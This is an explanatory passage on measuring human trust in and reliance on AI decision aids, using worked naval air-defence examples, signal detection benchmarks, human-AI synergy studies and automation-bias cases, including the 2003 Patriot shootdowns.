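This test made it hard to detect a link between trust and behaviour. Each person's measure came from at most 15 choices, and nobody could earn more than a dollar in bonuses. People also probably found the pictures easy to sort by eye, so even those who trusted the helper had little reason to use it. It is fairer to conclude that trust is one of several things that affect behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the correlation between people's stated reliance on an AI system and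 how often they followed its recommendations was 0.43, so stated reliance accounted for about 18% of the variation. A navy could reasonably use such a questionnaire to see whether a software update has shaken a whole crew's trust, but not to predict what one officer will do on a particular night.

### Two hundred tracks

To measure behaviour, evaluators usually have people judge each case without the aid, then show them the aid's answer and let them change their minds. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on reliance and found that 20 used this sequence.

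Suppose an officer does this for 200 tracks, half of them hostile, and never changes an answer that the aid agrees with.

| Who is right at first | Tracks | Officer switches to the aid's label | Officer's final answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 149 | – | 149 |
| Only the aid | 37 | 20 | 20 |
| Only the officer | 11 | 5 | 6 |
| Neither | 3 | – | 0 |
| Total | 200 | 25 | 175 |

The officer starts at 80% and finishes at 87.5%. The aid has helped, but the officer would have reached 93% by following it every time.

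The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of final answers that match the aid's. Here it is 177 out of 200, or 88.5%. This can overstate reliance, because an officer who never looked at the aid would still agree with it on 152 tracks, or 76%. The switching rate removes this overlap by measuring how often the officer adopts the aid's answer after initially disagreeing, which here is 25 out of 48 tracks, or 52%. Dividing the same 25 switches by all 200 tracks gives 12.5%, so a report should always give the denominator.

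### Weight of advice

Switching rates suit labels. When the aid gives a number, the commander can move part of the way towards it, and researchers measure how far:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (aid's estimate − first estimate)

If a commander expects a column to reach a bridge in 10 hours, the planning aid estimates 6, and the commander settles on 7, the weight of advice is (7 − 10) / (6 − 10), or 0.75. A value of 0 means the commander ignored the aid, and 1 means the commander adopted its figure.

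The evaluator can compare the weight the commander gave the aid with the weight it deserved. In the earlier attack example, the aid's figure was 70 and the 1980 formula raised the commander's estimate from 40 to 64, a weight of 0.8. A commander who moved only to 52 would have given the aid a weight of 0.4, half the formula's weight.

The measure is undefined when the commander's initial estimate equals the aid's, and erratic when the two are close. A commander who starts at 6.5 hours, receives an estimate of 6 from the aid and ends at 7 gets a weight of −1 for a half-hour change. Averages can also mislead, because a staff in which half the officers ignore the aid and half adopt its estimate has the same average weight as one in which every officer moves halfway towards it.

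### Alarms and silence

An officer can follow an aid by acting when it raises an alarm or by relaxing when it does not. Human-factors researchers often call the first "compliance" and the second "reliance". Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues note in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?* that trust may not perfectly predict either one.

The difference can matter more than the overall switching rate. Suppose that in 24 of the 48 disagreements the aid labels an aircraft hostile after the officer labeled it harmless, and that in the other 24 the labels are reversed. Two officers could each switch 25 times and score 87.5% but make different errors. One who accepts 20 of the alarms and 5 of the clearances could finish with 5 missed attackers and 20 harmless aircraft labeled hostile. One who accepts 5 alarms and 20 clearances could finish with 20 missed attackers and 5 harmless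 aircraft labeled hostile.

The right balance also changes with the base rate of hostile aircraft. When they are rare, most alarms are false, so a sensible officer checks the alarms and mostly relaxes about aircraft the aid has not flagged. To measure how much the officer relaxes, testers need to know what the officer does while the aid is silent, for example how often the officer opens the radar record of an aircraft the aid has cleared.

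### Two ratios for appropriate reliance

Agreement and switching rates show how often the officer follows the aid, but not whether the aid was right. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposes two ratios that take this into account. Both ratios exclude every case where the person and the AI agree at first, because those cases don't show whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment.

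relative AI reliance = switches to correct advice / cases where only the AI was right at first

relative self-reliance = refusals of wrong advice / cases where only the person was right at first

The officer's relative AI reliance is 20/37, or 54%. The officer's relative self-reliance is 6/11, or 55%.

Both scores are close to the 50% expected from an officer who tossed a coin over every disagreement. This officer accepts 54% of the good advice and 45% of the bad, and with only 11 cases of bad advice, the gap could easily be luck. The confidence interval for the 55% score on rejecting bad advice runs from about 23% to 83%.

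The same check applies to Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment, in which 199 people sorted hotel reviews into genuine and fake. Without explanations of the AI's advice, relative AI reliance was 30% and relative self-reliance was 72%. This means people accepted 30% of the correct advice and 28% of the wrong advice, so they were mostly just reluctant to switch. The researchers, however, took the 72% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. When the researchers highlighted the words behind the AI's verdict, people accepted 39% of the correct advice and 31% of the wrong advice, which is better, but the gap is still small.

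The ratios can also move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), example-based explanations raised relative AI reliance and lowered relative self-reliance. An evaluator who reported only relative AI reliance would have called the explanations a success.

A percentage point of AI reliance affects accuracy more than three times as much as a point of self-reliance, because the officer meets 37 cases where only the aid is right and 11 where only the officer is. With self-reliance unchanged, the officer would have to accept the aid's label in at least 32 of those 37 cases to beat the aid alone. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance "appropriate" only when people with the AI's help do better than either could alone.

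### Relying too little, or on the wrong labels

Many researchers use a simpler definition, in which following wrong advice is over-reliance and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that this definition leads to contradictions, and the 200 tracks contain one. The aid is wrong about 14 tracks, and the officer's final answer matches the aid's on 8 of them (57%). The aid is right about the other 186, and the officer rejects its answer on 17 of them (9%). A tester comparing 57% with 9% might warn the officer to trust the aid less, even though the officer would do better by following it every time.

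The trouble, according to Guo and colleagues, is that the usual definition mixes two different failings. A person may side with the AI too often or too rarely overall. Or the person may side with it about as often as they should, but in the wrong cases. To separate these, they compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and always makes the best use of it. For the officer, the calculation goes like this:

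1. Find the better score from always following one party. Always following the aid gets 186 tracks right.
2. Find the best score an ideal officer could get by choosing between the two answers on each track.
3. Find the best score an ideal officer could get while siding with the aid exactly as often as the real one did, in 25 of the 48 disagreements.
4. Subtract the score in step 3 from the score in step 2. This is the reliance loss, the cost of siding with the aid too rarely or too often.
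5. Subtract the real officer's 175 from the score in step 3. This is the discrimination loss, the cost of choosing the wrong tracks on which to side with it.

The ideal scores depend on what the officer could have noticed. Suppose the aid is right in only 2 of the 10 disagreements about helicopters, but in 35 of the other 38. An ideal officer would overrule the aid on every helicopter, accept its label on everything else, and get 192 tracks right. An ideal officer who could side with the aid only 25 times would get about 181. The real officer therefore loses 11 tracks by relying on the aid too little and 6 by choosing badly when to rely on it.

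| What the officer could have noticed | Ideal score | Ideal score when siding with the aid 25 times | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing that separates good labels from bad | 186 | 173.5 | 12.5 | None |
| Whether the aircraft is a helicopter | 192 | 181 | 11 | 6 |
| Every mistake, as if in hindsight | 197 | 185 | 12 | 10 |

In the top row, the real officer's 175 is slightly above the ideal average because of luck. The reliance loss hardly changes from row to row, so the evaluator can be fairly confident that this officer follows the aid too rarely. The discrimination loss ranges from 0 to 10 tracks, so the evaluator has to know what information was on the screen before blaming the officer for missing it.

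Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the gap between the scores in steps 2 and 1, which allows comparisons between experiments. The division is impossible when the gap is zero, as in the top row, where even an ideal officer would gain nothing from judging the tracks alone first.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed three well-known experiments. In one, on law-school admission questions, the original researchers had suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis found that people followed the AI more than was ideal, but that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions. In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that the experiment could hardly have shown any benefit from combining them. Guo and colleagues' main analysis used ideal scores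 of the kind in the bottom row, which exaggerate what a person could have known, but they report that a more cautious estimate supported the same conclusions.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) illustrates why the separation matters. Adding explanations to AI advice raised a combined measure of appropriate reliance by 2 to 4 percentage points, but the researchers found no sign that explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect. People overrode wrong advice 40% of the time without explanations and 38% of the time with them.

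Guo and colleagues' method can also account for consequences, because the evaluator chooses how to score each outcome. Suppose officers use the label only to decide whether to send a fighter to look, and the evaluator gives 10 penalty points for a missed attacker and 1 for a wasted flight. The officer who accepts most alarms, with 5 missed attackers and 20 wasted flights, then gets 70 points. The aid alone, with 7 of each, gets 77, so the officer does better than the aid despite being right less often.

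The method assumes that the person has formed a judgment before seeing the advice, and that the final answer is either that judgment or the advice. It does not cover a commander who first estimates 10 hours, receives advice of 6, and settles on 7. Weight of advice is still the more practical measure in such cases.

### Measuring reliance on a plan

A commander may accept part of a drafted plan, rewrite it or use it only for ideas, so neither labels nor single numbers cover it. Raees and Papangelis found that researchers have mostly studied yes-or-no advice with a known right answer and have barely begun to develop measures for generative AI.

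Testers can partly measure reliance by planting errors in a plan. They might give a staff a machine-drafted plan that sends fuel trucks over a bridge too weak to carry them, and count how many such errors the staff catch. They should also count how many sound parts the staff needlessly change, since a staff that rewrites everything will catch every error. These counts correspond roughly to self-reliance and AI reliance. They cover only the parts of a plan that testers know to be right or wrong, so they are weak evidence of whether the commander was wise to accept its main idea.

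### Exercises, field trials and live operations

In an exercise, testers know what every aircraft is and can pause the exercise, so they can have officers judge first and can calculate both ratios and both losses. They should use real officers, because 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed relied on novices. They should also allow time for habits to form, since Porter and Fealing's participants took about 15 items on average to settle into a steady pattern, and 12% never did.

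The testers' main difficulty is that a good aid makes few mistakes, so they would need about 1,800 tracks to collect 100 cases in which only the officer is right. They can add more of the aid's known mistakes, but officers may then notice that the aid is worse than usual and rightly stop following it. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, an AI that was normally 86% accurate was right about only half of the reviews people saw, so their reluctance to follow it was reasonable.

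Making officers judge before they see the aid's answer can also change the behaviour testers want to measure. When Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment on predicting re-arrests, people who made their own prediction first had a smaller reliance loss than people who saw the AI's answer straight away. An officer at sea who sees the label and the track together may therefore do worse than the exercise suggests.

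Recording a first judgment on every track would slow officers down during a field trial, when they are doing something close to their real job. Testers can instead hide the label for a few seconds on a random tenth of the tracks and ask for a judgment then. They would need about 2,000 tracks to match the 200 in the exercise. On the other tracks, they can log how often officers accept alarms and clearances. They can work out the ratios later for the sampled tracks whose identity they confirm. Testers can give TOAST at the end of a watch, and low scores for understanding may explain odd behaviour in the log.

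In live operations, nobody should hide a label from an officer for research, and the correct answer may never be known. That rules out the ratios and Guo and colleagues' losses as routine measures. That leaves the log, which can be used to measure how often officers accept alarms and clearances, how long they take, and whether they open the underlying record first. Mezzacappa (2025) notes that the US Department of Defense's responsible AI strategy lists warfighter trust among its tenets and calls for a testing framework that includes real-time monitoring.

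A live log is best for spotting changes in how officers respond to the aid. If officers on one ship accepted 85% of alarms in March, taking twenty seconds over each, and accept 99% in June, taking two seconds, they may have learned that the aid is good or they may have stopped checking. The monitoring team should also record workload, because an officer with eleven tracks and one minute will accept everything, even if they distrust the aid. A three-item questionnaire after the watch takes seconds and helps distinguish an officer who trusted the labels from one who had no time to question them. Only later checks on a sample of the aircraft can show whether the officer was right to accept the labels.

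## Judging whether the commander and the aid decide better together

In the 200-track exercise, the aid raised the officer's accuracy from 80% to 87.5%, still below the aid's own 93%. Researchers call it human augmentation when a person does better with an aid than without it, and synergy when the pair does better than either could alone. The exercise showed augmentation but not synergy. To test for both, an evaluator has to score the officer alone, the aid alone and the two together on comparable tracks.

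The evaluator also needs to know how well the commander and the aid could have done together. *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) calculates this for several ways of combining a person's judgment with an aid's, then tests which one people's performance came closest to. The calculations use two measures, sensitivity and the response criterion.

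### Sensitivity and the response criterion

In signal detection theory, the standard mathematics of telling a signal from noise, each track gives the officer an impression somewhere on a scale from harmless-looking to hostile-looking. Hostile aircraft tend to fall higher on the scale, but poor radar returns and odd flying blur the impressions, so the bell curves for hostile and harmless aircraft overlap. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations. The response criterion, c, is the point on the scale above which the officer calls an aircraft hostile. Evaluators calculate both from the hit rate and the false-alarm rate:

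d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. The officer correctly identifies 80% of hostile aircraft and 80% of harmless ones. Since z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.2) is −0.84, the officer's d′ is 1.68 and c is 0. The aid's d′ is 2.95. A d′ of 0 means guessing, and 5 is nearly perfect.

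Suppose a warning of an attack makes the officer jumpy enough to flag 95% of hostile aircraft and 48% of harmless ones. If half the aircraft are hostile, accuracy drops from 80% to about 73%. But d′ is still 1.68, so the officer can tell the two kinds of aircraft apart as well as before. Only the criterion has moved, to −0.8. An evaluator who looked only at accuracy might mistakenly send this officer for more training in reading radar.

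The best criterion depends on how likely the aircraft was to be hostile before the officer looked at it. If that probability is p and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best criterion is the natural logarithm of (1 − p)/p, divided by d′ (*Online Supplement 1*, an appendix to a study of aided detection). At p = 0.5 it is 0. When hostile aircraft are rare, it is well above 0, so the officer should demand more evidence before calling an aircraft hostile.

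### Benchmarks for the officer and the track aid

The best possible method is **optimal weighting**. Instead of a bare label, the aid shows how strong its evidence is, as a number on the same kind of scale as the officer's impression. The officer multiplies each number by its owner's d′ and adds them. To see why this works, call the weights a and b. The peaks for hostile and harmless aircraft are then a × d′₁ + b × d′₂ apart, and the standard deviation of the sum is √(a² + b²). The ratio of the two is the joint d′, and it is largest when the weights are proportional to the sensitivities:

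joint d′ = √(d′₁² + d′₂²)

For the officer and the aid, this is √(1.68² + 2.95²), or 3.40, which gives 95.5% accuracy when half the tracks are hostile. Squared sensitivities add here, as credibilities do in the 1980 formula. *Bayesian Alternation during Tactile Augmentation*, a study of how people combine two senses, uses an equivalent formula for the variance of the combined estimate.

Under **equal weighting**, the officer adds the two numbers. The joint d′ is (d′₁ + d′₂)/√2, or 3.28, and accuracy is 94.9%. Getting the weights right therefore improves accuracy only slightly here, and most of the gain comes from using the aid's graded evidence at all.

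The other methods need only the label. With a **contingent criterion**, the officer sets a new criterion after each label. After a hostile label, the aircraft is 93% likely to be hostile, so the officer's best criterion drops to −1.54 and the officer overrules the aid only if the aircraft looks very harmless. After a "not hostile" label, the best criterion is +1.54. Over 1,000 tracks, this officer would overrule about 17 of the aid's 70 wrong labels and 8 of its 930 right ones, for an accuracy of 93.9%.

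Under **best decides**, the more accurate of the two, here the aid, makes every decision. Under **probability matching**, the officer defers to the aid in a random 93% of their disagreements, because the aid is right 93% of the time. *Posterior Probability Matching and Human Perceptual Decision Making* calls this strategy surprising because the person sometimes chooses the answer that is less likely to be right, although many studies have found people doing it. Under **coin flip**, the officer settles each disagreement with a fair coin, so the pair's accuracy is the average of their individual accuracies.

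| Method | Joint d′ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | 3.40 | 95.5% |
| Equal weighting | 3.28 | 94.9% |
| Contingent criterion, best settings | 3.09 | 93.9% |
| Best decides | 2.95 | 93.0% |
| Probability matching | 2.82 | 92.1% |
| Coin flip | 2.21 | 86.5% |

Bartlett and McCarley also tested a rule that treats an aircraft as hostile if either the officer or the aid flags it. When half the tracks are hostile, this rule is 86.5% accurate, the same as the coin-flip method, but its d′ is higher, at 2.85. It misses 7 of 500 hostile aircraft and wrongly flags 128 of 500 harmless ones. A commander who uses flags only to decide where to point a camera might prefer this rule to every method in the table.

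All these figures assume that the officer's errors are independent of the aid's. If both work from the same blurred radar picture, their errors correlate and the best score they can reach together drops. At a correlation of 0.57, the officer's impression adds nothing to the aid's evidence. An evaluator also could not tell probability matching from optimal weighting in a trial of 200 tracks, because the benchmarks are close together and chance alone can move a score of 93% by up to about 3.5 points either way. Narrowing that margin to one point takes about 2,500 tracks.

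### How people did against the benchmarks

Bartlett and McCarley ran three experiments at Flinders University in Australia, using an aid as accurate as the track aid. Participants looked at squares filled with random blue and orange dots and decided which colour was more common. Each dot had only a 52% chance of being the dominant colour. In the cover story, the squares were mineral samples, and the aid was a chemical test that was right 93% of the time.

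Each person judged 100 samples alone and 100 with the aid, after practising both. The aid's verdict appeared before the sample, and after each answer people saw whether they were right. In the first and third experiments, the aid also gave the strength of its evidence, as in "Orange 2.14". In the second, it gave only the colour. In the third, people gained five points for each right answer and lost five for each wrong one. The researchers treated orange as the signal.

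| Experiment | People analysed | Hit and false-alarm rates alone | Hit and false-alarm rates with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Graded evidence | 36 | 82%, 14% | 90%, 10% |
| 2. Label only | 36 | 83%, 13% | 89%, 8% |
| 3. Graded evidence and points | 36 | 82%, 14% | 90%, 10% |

The aid raised people's accuracy from about 84% to about 90%, but they would have reached 93% by copying it. Across the pooled experiments, people's d′ was 1.00 below optimal weighting, 0.92 below equal weighting, 0.69 below the best contingent criterion and 0.29 below best decides. It was 0.11 below probability matching and 0.27 above coin flip, so people came closest to the two least efficient methods. For the officer with the track aid, these gaps imply an accuracy between 88% and 91%, depending on the benchmark.

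Neither the points nor seeing the strength of the aid's evidence made a detectable difference. People in the second experiment, who saw only a colour, improved slightly more than those in the first.

People were probably not using probability matching, even though their scores were close to what it would produce. Someone who defers to the aid 93% of the time leans much further towards its answer than these participants did. Their criterion moved in the right direction after each verdict but only about half as far as it should have, to −0.54 instead of −1.19 after "orange" and to 0.60 instead of 1.19 after "blue". An officer using the track aid who shifted only half as far as the best setting would overrule about 37 wrong labels in 1,000 tracks, but also 50 right ones. Accuracy would be 91.7%, lower than the aid's own.

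The data fitted equally well with another explanation, that each person may have given way to the aid at random at some personal rate, with those rates spread evenly from never to always. Bartlett and McCarley thought the timid criterion more plausible, because it would be odd for people to have no common tendency at all. The difference matters to a navy because an officer with a timid criterion overrules the aid mainly when the aircraft looks clearly different from its label, so some of those objections deserve attention. An objection from an officer who gives way at random doesn't indicate that the difference was clear.

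The participants were mostly young adults doing a 45-minute task for ten Australian dollars, and sorting dots is far from running an air-defence watch. But they knew the aid's accuracy, got immediate feedback and had no other work to do, advantages that an officer at sea lacks. Later studies, including *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task*, found the same pattern in more realistic tasks. *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*, by Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues, reanalysed five experiments in which people decided whether two photographs showed the same person. People helped by a face-recognition system consistently did worse than the system alone. Changing how the aid presents its evidence did not help either, as the title of another follow-up, Bartlett and McCarley's *No Effect of Cue Format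 on Automation Dependence*, indicates.

Distance from the ideal can mislead an evaluator who compares aids of different quality. In Bartlett and McCarley's *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, aids that were right 85% or 96% of the time improved people's performance, but one that was right 60% of the time did not. Yet people came closer to the ideal as the aid got worse. Bartlett's doctoral thesis, *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (2018), explains that the best strategy with a very poor aid is to ignore it. With a 60% aid, the 80% officer could reach only 81% by optimal weighting, so ignoring the aid lowers accuracy by one point. With a 96% aid, the same officer could reach 97.4%, so ignoring it lowers accuracy by more than 17 points.

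### Soldiers and a rifle-mounted aid

Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) applied the same measures to a military aid. A device on a soldier's rifle sends a laser query, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet answers it. If no answer comes, the target may be an enemy, a civilian, or a friend whose transponder is broken. *Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009), the closing report of the Canadian defence project behind the study, explains how the researchers measured reliance. They counted a shot at an enemy as a hit and a shot at a friend as a false alarm, worked out the best criterion for the situation, and compared it with the criterion each participant used.

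Suppose half the targets are friends, the device gets no answer from 20% of friends, and enemies never answer. A silent target then has an 83% chance of being an enemy. For a soldier whose d′ is 1.68, the best criterion is about −0.96 if both mistakes are equally bad. A soldier whose criterion is −0.3 relies on the silence too little, and one whose criterion is −1.5 relies on it too much. But if shooting a friend is five times as bad as sparing an enemy, the best criterion is 0, and both soldiers rely on the silence too much. The evaluator therefore has to decide how bad each mistake is before judging whether a soldier relies on the device too much or too little.

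Participants who thought the device more reliable trusted it more, and those who trusted it more relied on it more. The direct link between belief and reliance was weak, and people had difficulty estimating the device's reliability. Bryant reports that their trust and reliance became appropriate when the researchers told them how reliable it was. Knowing this is not always enough, since Bartlett and McCarley's participants also knew their aid's accuracy and still used it badly. Bartlett and McCarley also cite Wang and colleagues' study as one in which people moved their criterion in the right direction but not far enough.

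### Evidence from hundreds of experiments

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023 to find out how often people and AI do better together than either does alone. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI.

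The average conceals a large split. When the AI was better than the person, the pair did 0.54 worse than the AI. When the person was better, the pair did 0.46 better than the person. One group of researchers had used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

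Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. Habit may also explain part of the split. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, the person made the final decision. Someone who mostly keeps their own answer will score about what they would alone, which is the higher of the two scores only when they are better than the aid. The track aid is like the hotel-review case because it outperforms the person, beating the officer by 13 points.

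Some of the average loss may be an artefact of using the higher of two noisy scores as the standard, which sets it slightly too high. This error matters most when the person and the AI are about equally good, so it is unlikely to explain the large losses where the AI was well ahead. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the meta-analysis found no overall gain or loss among studies from 2022 and 2023, which raised the possibility that the problem was fading as the technology improved.

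Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the 2024 review for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. By late October 2026 they had 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI did 0.53 better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever was better, the people alone or the AI alone. The second figure rests on only 171 results, because most of the experiments never tested the AI by itself. The researchers checked samples of only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so some of the extracted numbers may be wrong, but such errors are unlikely to have produced the overall pattern, because it agrees with the 2024 review.

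The planning aid may fare better than the track aid. In the 2024 review, the loss was concentrated in tasks where people chose from a fixed list of answers. When they created something, such as text or an image, the pair did 0.19 better than the better of the two alone, though that gain could have been due to chance. The 2026 update found more synergy when people and AI handled different parts of a task. A staff could have the aid work out fuel and travel times while the officers judge how the enemy will react. The evidence for dividing work this way is still weak, because the 2024 review found only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance, and the 2026 result is a correlation across studies that differed in many other ways.

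### When the officer still adds accuracy

When the officer and the aid agree, the aid's label normally stands, so the officer can add accuracy only by overruling the aid and being right more often than wrong. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves that this condition is necessary and sufficient for synergy when the AI is the more accurate of the two. In the 200-track exercise, the officer overruled the aid 23 times and was right 6 times and wrong 17 times, so the officer got 11 fewer tracks right than the aid.

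Campagner and colleagues then examined seven medical studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and made a final decision. They found synergy in three studies, where the clinicians alone were at least slightly more accurate than the AI. In the other four, the AI was more accurate, and when clinicians overruled it, they were wrong more often than right. For example, radiologists reading knee scans were right 76% of the time alone and 77% with the AI, while the AI alone was right 80% of the time.

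The researchers call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI can discourage people from stepping in, but their own counts suggest otherwise. In the four studies without synergy, clinicians who were wrong when the AI was right kept their own answer between 59% and 84% of the time. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they gave in only 9% to 15% of the time. They overrode the AI often, and too often when it was right. With a strong AI there are more cases in which only the AI is right, so a stubborn person does more harm.

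People are most likely to overrule correctly when they have information that the aid lacks. Psychologists call these "broken leg" cases, after Paul Meehl's example in which a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema, but the person using it knows he has just broken his leg. An officer who has heard on the radio that a friendly helicopter is returning with a faulty transponder has good reason to reject a hostile label. If the officer overruled only 30 labels in 1,000 tracks, 20 of them correctly, accuracy would rise from 93% to 94%.

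The aid can also help by showing which of its labels are doubtful. Bartlett and McCarley suggest a simple rule that their participants could have used: follow the aid when its evidence is strong and decide for oneself when it is weak. With the best cut-off, an officer using the track aid would judge only the 13% of tracks on which the aid's evidence is weakest. The aid labels 66% of those correctly, so an officer who labels 80% of them correctly would raise overall accuracy to 94.8%. That is nearly as good as optimal weighting and requires no arithmetic on watch. However, it assumes that the officer is still right 80% of the time on those tracks, and tracks that are hard for the aid may be hard for people too.

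*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) offers some evidence that people can use such signals. Participants worked with AI systems that were all right 66% of the time but differed in how well their stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. This was measured by the area under the curve, which runs from 0.5 (useless) to 1 (perfect). For each increase of 0.1, the pair's accuracy rose by about 2 percentage points relative to the better of the person and the AI working alone. The participants in the dot experiments, however, gained nothing from graded evidence. They may have had less reason to look at it because their aid was rarely wrong, and a figure such as "2.14" is harder to interpret than a percentage.

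### Reasons other than accuracy

Vaccaro and colleagues accept that law, ethics or safety may rule out full automation. If a person has to make the decision anyway, the useful comparison is with that person alone, and by that standard the officer using the aid in the exercise is a success. Compared with the aid alone, though, the officer and the aid together mislabel 55 more aircraft in every 1,000. A navy may decide that having an accountable officer justifies those extra errors, but it should know how many there are.

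Keeping an officer in the decision does not guarantee that anyone exercises judgment. An officer who has a minute to check eleven tracks and accepts every label is responsible for decisions that the aid in effect made. A commander can take more meaningful responsibility by deciding where the ship may use the aid and how strong the evidence must be before the aid flags an aircraft. The second choice sets the aid's criterion, which determines how many airliners are put at risk for each extra attacker caught. However sensitive the aid becomes, the commander must still decide what that number should be.

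People may also cope better with situations that the aid's developers never foresaw. In the strait, the aid is right only 75% of the time. If the officer is still right 80% of the time there and knows how far the aid has declined, the best contingent criterion yields 84%, better than either alone. But if the officer still treats the aid as 93% accurate, the pair is right only about 80% of the time, almost no better than the officer alone. Experiments give limited support to the hope that people will adjust. *Confirmation bias* describes a 2021 study in which Liu and colleagues tested people and AI on three difficult tasks, using examples unlike those the AI had learned from. Even on those examples, the teams did no better than the AI alone.

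## How over-trust and under-trust damage decisions

Over-trust makes an officer more likely to follow a wrong label from the track aid, which Tseng and Fogg called a gullibility error. Under-trust makes the officer more likely to reject a right label, which they called an incredulity error. Both errors are hard to see in a ship's log, where a careless acceptance looks the same as a careful one. They are easier to see in experiments, where the researchers know when the aid is wrong.

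### Missed events and wrong instructions in a flight simulator

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who had an automated monitor with people who did not. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives a fuller account of what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a moving target lined up with a symbol for their own aircraft. They also had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. There were 100 of these events over eight trials of about eight minutes each.

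Half the students had a monitor that announced events and gave instructions. It missed six events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The researchers had warned the students that the monitor could fail in both ways and told them that the gauges and the map were always right.

| Average per student | With the monitor | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the 6 that the monitor did not announce | 2.4 | 0.2 |
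| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.9 | – |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The top row shows errors of omission and the second row errors of commission. Nearly a quarter of the students with the monitor followed all six wrong instructions, although the correct readings were on the same screen.

Over all 100 events, the students with the monitor gave about five more correct responses than those without it. They gave about 11 more on ordinary events and about 6 fewer on the 12 events where the monitor failed. The abstract of the 1999 article stresses that people without the monitor did better, and Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) said the gap should cause alarm about cockpit automation. The monitor did more good than harm unless a mistake on one of the 12 events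 mattered at least 1.8 times as much as a mistake on an ordinary event. On a warship it could easily matter that much, since an enemy will try to create the situations in which an aid fails.

The students underestimated the monitor's reliability but still relied on it when they should not have. It announced 94% of events, and 94% of its instructions were right, but on average the students estimated both figures at about 82%. They probably relied on it because the joystick needed constant attention, and waiting for an announcement took less effort than watching the gauges. An evaluator who found low trust scores among a ship's officers could not conclude that they were safe from automation bias.

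Skitka considered two explanations for errors of commission. People may act on an instruction without looking at anything else, or they may see the conflicting gauge and give it too little weight. Logging whether officers open the radar record before they accept a label would help distinguish the two.

### Aids that are consistently accurate

A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote in their study of cadets, found that people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. The track aid shows why. When 2% of aircraft are hostile, only 14 of the roughly 9,100 aircraft it clears are attackers. An officer who checked the radar record of every cleared aircraft would find about one mistake in every 650. Most people would stop checking after a few hundred records without a mistake.

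Kahn and colleagues conclude that higher accuracy makes automation bias more likely. The review's comparison supports a narrower claim, because the other aids differed in steadiness as well as accuracy. A user who misses a larger share of an aid's failures can also still end up with fewer errors overall if the aid fails less often. For example, if an aid fails on 7% of tracks and its user catches a fifth of the failures, 5.6% of tracks end up wrong. An aid that fails on 25% of tracks leaves 10% wrong even if its user catches three-fifths of the failures.

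### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a US Army air-defence system that can identify incoming aircraft and missiles and fire at them without a human command. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units misclassified two coalition aircraft as threats and shot them down, killing three people. In a third incident, friendly forces mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) traces the shootdowns to how the Army set up Patriot and trained its crews. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default because a ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide. Critics of the training said it drilled crews in fixed routines and gave them little practice in judgment. Patriot had also been seen as a success in the 1991 Gulf War. Crews learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system without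 question.

In some of the incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode, which required a person to approve the shot, and that person approved firing on a wrongly identified track. A later researcher wrote that a semi-automatic system with badly trained staff is "de facto a fully automated system". In the records, such an approval looks like human control. Only other evidence, such as how long the operator took or what else they looked at, could show whether anyone had questioned the identification.

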